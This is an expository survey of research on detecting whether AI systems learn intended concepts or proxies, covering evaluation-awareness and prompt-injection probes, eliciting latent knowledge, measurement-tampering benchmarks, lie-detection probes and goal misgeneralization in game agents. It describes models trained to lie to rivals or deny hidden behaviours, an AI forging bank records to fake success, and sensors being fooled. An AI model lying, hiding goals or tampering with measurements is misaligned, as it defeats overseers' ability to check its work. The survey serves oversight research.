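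Better training data deals with the problem more directly. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes for detecting whether a language model is processing a test question or a real user's request. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so a probe can learn the format instead of the purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue dataset as informal tests. This gave all four combinations of purpose and format.

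| Share of prompts classified as tests | Formal tests | Informal tests | Informal requests | Requests in test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on formal tests and informal requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly, and training a second probe on all four kinds largely corrected this. But all the requests, including the rewritten ones, came from a single collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the tests drew on that collection. The second probe may therefore have learned to recognise the collection.

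Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar benefit for probes that detect instructions hidden by attackers in the text an AI agent reads. Adding harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and formatting, while keeping the same type of classifier, cut the median false alarm rate from 59% to 17% on conversations identical to attacked ones except for the attack. Both versions of the probes scored nearly perfectly on the usual evaluation. The new probes were less reliable at catching attacks in applications they had not been trained on.

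## Questions whose true and believed answers usually agree

Adding examples that separate two concepts helps only if someone can label those examples correctly. This is hard when the concepts are what is true and what a person would judge to be true, the pair that matters most in overseeing capable AI systems. The two agree on easy questions but can differ on hard ones, and where they differ, people can't supply the right labels because their own judgement is wrong. A model trained on human judgements could therefore learn either concept and look equally good to the people checking it.

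In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is to find patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output doesn't. To test a method for doing this, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can check the results, and a model that gets some of those questions wrong in a known way.

### Quirky language models

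In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compiled 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a particular mistake when it names Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 37 + 15 = 62. When asked about capitals, he picks the most populous city in the region. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

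The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" finetunes models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Its main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the model gives the correct answer, so the probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. On Bob's questions, the two often differ, and a probe that learned to predict the model's answer will repeat Bob's mistakes.

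They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards. A probe trained to read Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions. A probe trained to read the correct answers on Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The researchers then calculated how much of this gap each probe closed:

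share of gap = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

The first column shows results for questions of every difficulty, for which the upper figure is 0.89. Probes on *contrast pairs* read the activations after each of the two possible answers, instead of after the question alone.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference between average activations | 76% | 69% |
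| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search (unsupervised) | 66% | 54% |
| Main direction of difference in contrast pairs (unsupervised) | 66% | 54% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, although it was trained only on Alice's easy ones. It closed 92% of the gap for product reviews but only 40% for science questions.

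A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own questions scored 0.862 on his hard ones, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Fine-tuning had taught the models to give Bob's answers without removing their information about the correct ones.

### Which answer the probe follows

On the questions used for training, the correct answer was also the model's answer, so the labels can't explain why these probes followed the truth. Which one a probe follows depends on which is easier to read from the activations, and this changes from layer to layer. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. For the scores in the table, they chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing, on the kind of question it was trained on, was at least 95% of the largest improvement at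 any layer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that probing a model's last layers can give completely misleading results. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. For a probe trained only on ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. On rival prompts the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is always 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

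Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B, by rewarding it for playing the game, until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the true bit, and even the ally-only probe scored 1.000 at some earlier layers, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to erase the truth.

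The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many examples. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have just read a stored copy of it. The second probe also needed labelled rival prompts, which overseers would not have for a truly hard question. Checking a probe on more ally prompts doesn't show how well it will do on rival ones. For one version of the prompt, two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally prompts scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival prompts.

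Choosing an earlier layer isn't always safer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 of a 32-layer model. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements ("Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, and they ranked them well only from the middle layers on. The rule that Mallen and colleagues used would probably have picked one of the misleading early layers, because it considers only the kind of question the probe trained on. Truth became readable at a later layer for arithmetic than for simple facts, so no fixed layer suits every subject.

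### Detecting the character instead of the mistake

An overseer might not need the correct answer if a detector could warn that the model's answer is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and combined their outputs for each question into a list *x*. They then measured how far *x* lies from the average for Alice's easy questions, allowing for how much those questions vary:

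distance = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)),

where μ is the average list and Σ is its covariance. The detector never trains on one of Bob's questions. With the best types of probe, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

The names probably explain much of that score. Every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by detecting that the word was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the test with 16 names for each character and kept the test names out of the detector's training data. Detection became harder on most datasets. The best average AUROC for a detector without access to Bob-like examples was 0.852 on the language model Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well on every model and task.

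They also scored the detectors separately on questions where both characters give the same answer. The best detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.860 on those and 0.836 on questions where the answers differ. It was therefore detecting when the model answered as a Bob-like character, whether or not the answer was wrong. This could still be a useful warning, but only for models that switch between two ways of answering.

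The more worrying model might not switch between truthful and untruthful methods. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could always use one untruthful method that gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. There would then be no examples of truthful behaviour to compare with.

### A feature for truth and a feature for belief

One classifier might accept a statement if it is true, and another might accept it if well-informed people think it is true. The two agree on every statement that people can reliably check. Samuel Marks expects SHIFT, which removed gender features from the biography classifier, to fail in this case.

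Marks expects SHIFT to find the influential features fairly well, but expects problems when a person interprets them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to experts" would both be active on statements that experts rightly believe. They would differ on statements that experts get wrong, but a person who shares the experts' mistakes couldn't tell which feature was which.

Marks suggests interpreting features by their connections to other features as well as by the inputs that activate them. For example, if a feature depended on others that represent who is speaking or what textbooks claim, that would be a reason to suspect it represents belief.

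Models can represent truth and belief separately, at least in some cases. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes one probe for true statements and another for statements that people in a past era believed, and the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. But the researchers could build the second probe because they knew which old beliefs had turned out to be wrong, and nobody has a list of the mistakes that experts are making now.

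### Sensors that can be made to mislead

Marks is more hopeful about a related problem where the proxy is a set of sensor readings. A model that predicts what a camera will show must use information about the camera, while a model that predicts whether a diamond is still in its vault may not need to. A person could recognise a feature for cameras without knowing where the diamond is.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets of this kind. One consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, because the protector has left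 a rock of the same hardness and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description.

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. Researchers may train on the untrusted examples and their measurements but not on the true outcomes, as in the relaxed form of Marks's problem. In the untrusted vault programs used for training, one in five examples with three positive measurements is fake. A method's score is how often it ranks a real success above a fake one.

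The simplest approach is to train on the trusted examples and hope that the model learns the outcome instead of the measurements. Roger and colleagues also tried several less obvious ones:

- **Evidence of tampering:** train a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, since failed tampering often fools only some of the sensors.
- **Concept erasure:** remove the direction in the activations that best separates positive from negative measurements, then train a probe on the trusted examples.
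- **Exclusion:** train the model to predict each measurement everywhere, but train its overall verdict only on the trusted examples and on untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The second dataset consists of stories in which an AI system is told to make a profit but may forge its bank records instead. The search for evidence of tampering did best on these stories but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The search for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on the third dataset, which involves conditional edits to a text.

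In the fourth dataset, the most realistic, the task is to predict whether a program is correct, and the measurements are test results. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. None of the techniques came much closer than the baselines to the performance of a model trained on the true outcomes. This may be partly because an incorrect program that passes its tests leaves no trace like that of a rewritten sensor, although even predicting the test results was hard for the model.

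### Searching for knowledge without labels

If human labels are the source of the problem, one option is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method adds "Yes" and then "No" to each question, and trains a probe to turn the activations for the two versions into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. The loss for one question is

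(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that probes for properties other than knowledge can also minimize this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, let *h* be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the first term of the loss is (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0, so the probe achieves a perfect loss. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property.

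Their experiments show that unsupervised methods can find a belief instead of the truth, though. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many runs of CCS identified the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, each prompt described an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative at random. The methods then predicted the expert's opinion instead of the sentiment, because her opinion was more prominent in the activations.

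CCS shows a similar weakness on the quirky models. It closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could train on questions nobody can label.

Later methods have not solved this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character endorse one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractions do more harm. On politicians' statements, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual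 accuracy, even when models were prompted about accuracy. This was also true of a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

The intended concept also has to be already prominent to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes another method that searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to a model. The method did no better than chance when the "better" poems were defined as the ones that mentioned the sun.

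### How far truth and lie probes generalise

Supervised probes have improved more, though their results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to question answering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes also transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. These lies matter most here because the model's own answer differs from the user's belief.

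A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, including the sycophantic ones, so a general direction for truth seems to exist. But Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it. Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make sycophancy harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the original version of a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

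Probes for lying are meant to detect what a model believes, which may differ from the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they had learned in training. The trained lies came from 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, in this case a hidden behaviour that they denied. Each model's written reasoning confirmed that it knew about the behaviour. The median balanced accuracy of detectors that used activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

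Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reversed part of that result by training probes on a much larger set of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a falsehood. Its most flexible probe combines information from many words and several layers. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, yet the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Earlier that year, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* had advised organisations to use separate probes for different types of deception. The new result suggests that one probe can detect many types if its training data are varied enough.

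A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a simpler probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

Probes can now detect many lies that the text alone doesn't reveal, including some of a kind absent from their training. But they have not been tested on questions that people get wrong, where a model's own belief can differ from its estimate of what people believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, which a careful reader could check. A probe that learned "a careful reader would call this false" would fit those labels just as well. The hidden-goal test is evidence against that explanation, because no reader could tell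 the two denials apart. However, that test concerns what a model knows about itself, so it doesn't show how the probe would classify a flawed proof that every expert accepts.

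## Game-playing agents trained where two goals coincide

The targets so far have been answers, such as a smell rating, a profession or the truth of a statement. A game-playing agent has a goal instead, which is harder to identify. Researchers can compare a classifier's output with each label, but an agent outputs only moves. A move to the right could serve many goals, so they have to watch where a whole series of moves leads. The moves also determine what the agent sees next. If it heads straight for one corner of a maze, it may never come near an object in another corner, and researchers can't tell how it would have reacted. When it misses the object, it may have been pursuing something else or have got stuck.

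Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries moves and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates, so that two goals coincided in training but not in the test.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
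| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

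In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but half of them were useless in the test levels. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. The gem result is less clearly a mistake, because the test levels contained no yellow lines and training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

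### Separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill

To distinguish the two kinds of failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. (A policy is the agent's rule for choosing moves.) Either it is an *agent* trying to maximise some reward function *R*, or it is a *device* that follows some rule *d* without aiming at anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so its probability for the path is a weighted average:

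*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*),

where η is the weight given to each possibility beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns a low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its paths better on average.

They tested this in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. One policy went reliably to the square where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of its path's probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was an agent is

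1 / (1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) > 0.9999.

Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. Its figures were about 72 and 69, which made the probability only 0.067. The method therefore classified both policies correctly. However, someone has to list the possible goals and weight them, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward.

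For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used a simpler method, counting the runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin.

The researchers also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies, and neither part seemed to track the coin. The *actor* chooses the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses those estimates to adjust the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor with the same proxy as the critic would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it, but the agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

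### When agents learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations.
2. Some proxy goal correlates with the intended one in training but much less, or negatively, in the new environment.

Both conditions are common, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. The outcome also depends on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy has an advantage if it uses simpler features or if the agent achieves it more often. For example, the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests, because it needs a key before it can open any chest. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

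The second condition suggests a remedy, which is to separate the goals in some training levels. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In the maze, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region at the top right and gradually enlarged that region, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

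### Training on the levels with the most regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied more closely the share of levels they call *distinguishing*, where an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese.

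Ordinary training, which maximises average reward, can provably produce an agent that pursues only the proxy. Suppose that the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and that a share α of the training levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. The agent loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it may accept this agent's policy whenever α is no larger than ε, for instance when α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. But if 90% of levels after deployment distinguish the two goals, and the agent loses at least 0.5 in each, its average loss is at least 0.45.

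Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level θ and what the policy π earns there:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where *V* is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest, and training tries to make that regret as small as possible. This is the *minimax expected regret* objective. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including whatever it meets after deployment.

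Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals from 0.001% to 10%, then measured true and proxy reward separately on distinguishing levels. When these levels were rare in training, agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels earned low true reward but high proxy reward, a sign that they had learned the wrong goal. They learned the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training for the corner and for keys and chests, or about 1% for the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore cannot be assumed to be enough in other games.

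Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of it worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version edits levels as well as choosing them, and calculates the best possible reward exactly. Agents trained with it learned the true goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. If the edits could create distinguishing levels, training could succeed even when the original levels included none.

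The adversary serves the same purpose for agents as the decorrelated subsets do for beer reviews. It picks the levels with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could earn, and this increases the share of training data on which the two goals disagree. The beer method needs a record of the proxy, but regret depends only on the true reward, so nobody has to anticipate that the agent might learn to go to the corner. The selection also adapts during training. Once the agent pursues the cheese wherever it is, levels that distinguish the goals no longer cause unusual regret, and the adversary is less likely to choose them.

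Selecting levels by estimated regret can also fail here. In practice, the best possible reward in a level is unknown, so the program estimates regret using the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In keys and chests, the distinguishing levels have few chests, and an agent seldom does well in them by luck, so the estimate is too low and the adversary can miss these levels. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

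Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the two goals require different actions. This would be hard to ensure for questions that people get wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on a fallible evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

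### Predicting the goal from the training history

An agent's earlier training can also affect which goal it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

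Nothing in training required consistent choices between these pairs, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing *A* over *B* as

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(*A*) − score(*B*))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour. Their result came from a single pair of objects, so it is weak evidence about colour and shape in general.

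Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. To explain this, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. In their model, training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level *T*. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of *T*/2 each. Further training on a black cross starts from a total of *T*/2, so black and cross gain *T*/4 each. The values are now:

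- red: *T*/2
- black: *T*/4
- cross: 3*T*/4

The black cross is worth *T* and the red cross is worth 1.25*T*, so the model predicts that an agent offered both would prefer the red cross, its old goal, even though it had just trained successfully on the black one. The color black is also worth only half what it would have been without the first stage, because the cross shape already accounted for much of the reward.

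In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses 57 shared parameters for 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. All the agents were small networks of one design. The method still requires data on other agents' choices between separated objects, so it reduces the need for disagreement inputs but doesn't remove it.

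### Inside the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The researchers tested the network in 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside this region. Each maze had a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge.

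The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It sometimes went for the corner instead, and in some mazes it reached neither. Three distances predicted whether it would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

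The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was large. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. One could also describe it as having a single goal that weighs the cheese against the corner. The effect of the third distance is evidence against the version in which the agent weighs them efficiently, because such an agent would respond to how many steps away the cheese was, not how near it looked. The question of whether this agent pursues the cheese or the corner may therefore have no single answer. Predictions based on the distances are still wrong for about 18% of its choices.

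Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By eye, they identified 11 channels that were active near the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in the second case mean that the channels also carried some other information that affected behaviour.

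A stricter test gave weaker results. It measured the average change in the probabilities of moves over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels had more effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is smaller than it should be if the channels represented only the cheese's position.

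Changing a single activation could nevertheless redirect the agent. When they set one of the 32,768 activations at this stage, in channel 55, to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *t* moves on the direct path to the chosen square:

(π₁ × π₂ × … × π*ₜ*)^(1/*t*).

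In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the probability of each move along the path to the target square averaged 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-step path had those probabilities, the agent would follow the whole path about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. It might still arrive by a less direct route, but the control was partial, and weakest for squares far from the route to the top right. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track cheese.

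The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. A similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there when added, but not less likely when subtracted.

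The cheese vector seems mostly to hide the cheese rather than change the agent's goal. In most of the examples, the agent behaved as it did when the cheese was absent, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Even an agent that sought only the corner could have a channel that encodes the cheese's location. The edit to channel 55 is better evidence that this agent uses that information to choose its destination, though it doesn't show how the network selects between the cheese and the corner. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies that question in a game where an agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order before reaching a gem.

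### Looking for the objective itself

Some researchers hope to read an agent's objective from its internals without first guessing what it might be. *High level interpretability detecting an AIs objectives* argues for this because an agent could behave well for deceptive reasons. It suggests that agents probably have an internal objective that they use to select actions. *Trying to isolate objectives*, an early attempt to find such an objective in a game-playing network, acknowledges at the start that much of its approach wasn't well thought out.

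Researchers have had more success finding plans, especially in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can't undo a bad push. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn to plan internally even though nobody built planning into it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular channels, in which strong activation at a location means that a box there will be pushed in the channel's direction.

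A plan shows where the agent is about to go, which could warn overseers in advance. But a plan to run to the end of a CoinRun level would look the same whether the agent was after the coin or the wall. *Pacing outside the box RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban* presents work on plans as a first step towards finding and modifying the goals behind them.

An agent may also not represent the intended goal at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When requests were triggered by the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained may have been slightly different, because it missed the coin less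 often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. If an agent doesn't represent the coin, an investigator could discover that it ignores coins but could not redirect it to them by adjusting a coin feature, the way Mini and colleagues redirected an agent by adjusting a cheese feature.

Another option is to train agents that are easier to understand. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules. In a small grid where the goal and some lava were always in the same places, the tree helped the researcher detect that the agent had learned the wrong goal and then correct it. It is unclear whether such trees could handle much harder tasks.

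*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a direct test for explanations of agents. Researchers train a separate agent on each of several goals, show people a game state with an explanation of the agent's decision, and ask which goal the agent was pursuing. They treat the goal used in training as the correct answer. That answer would be wrong for an agent like the one in CoinRun, so the researchers would first have to check the agent's behaviour in levels where the goals require different actions.

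### Whether there is one goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. On one common definition, a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming it has this goal predicts its behaviour. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and it might or might not settle for getting the cheese tomorrow. Someone can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there is no general way to tell which version is right.

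They don't think that looking inside the system solves this. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might search only for something yellow and still be looking for cheese, because in its world the yellow things are cheese. The agent that preferred yellow gems to red lines is a real example of how seeking a colour and seeking a kind of object can lead to different choices.

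Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be read from a network's internals, partly because, as they mention, the choice of classifier might be responsible. They also used raw weights, while most of the methods described so far use activations on particular inputs. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have easily shown which task each had learned.

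Their argument about descriptions is stronger, but it applies mainly to the open question of what an agent's goal is. Developers often ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent will go to the cheese or the corner when the two are in different places. That question has an answer for each maze, even if the answers vary. In Brown and Young's experiments, a single ranking of objects predicted most choices, so their agents come closer to having one stable set of preferences than the agent that Mini and colleagues studied. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, but admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations didn't cover.

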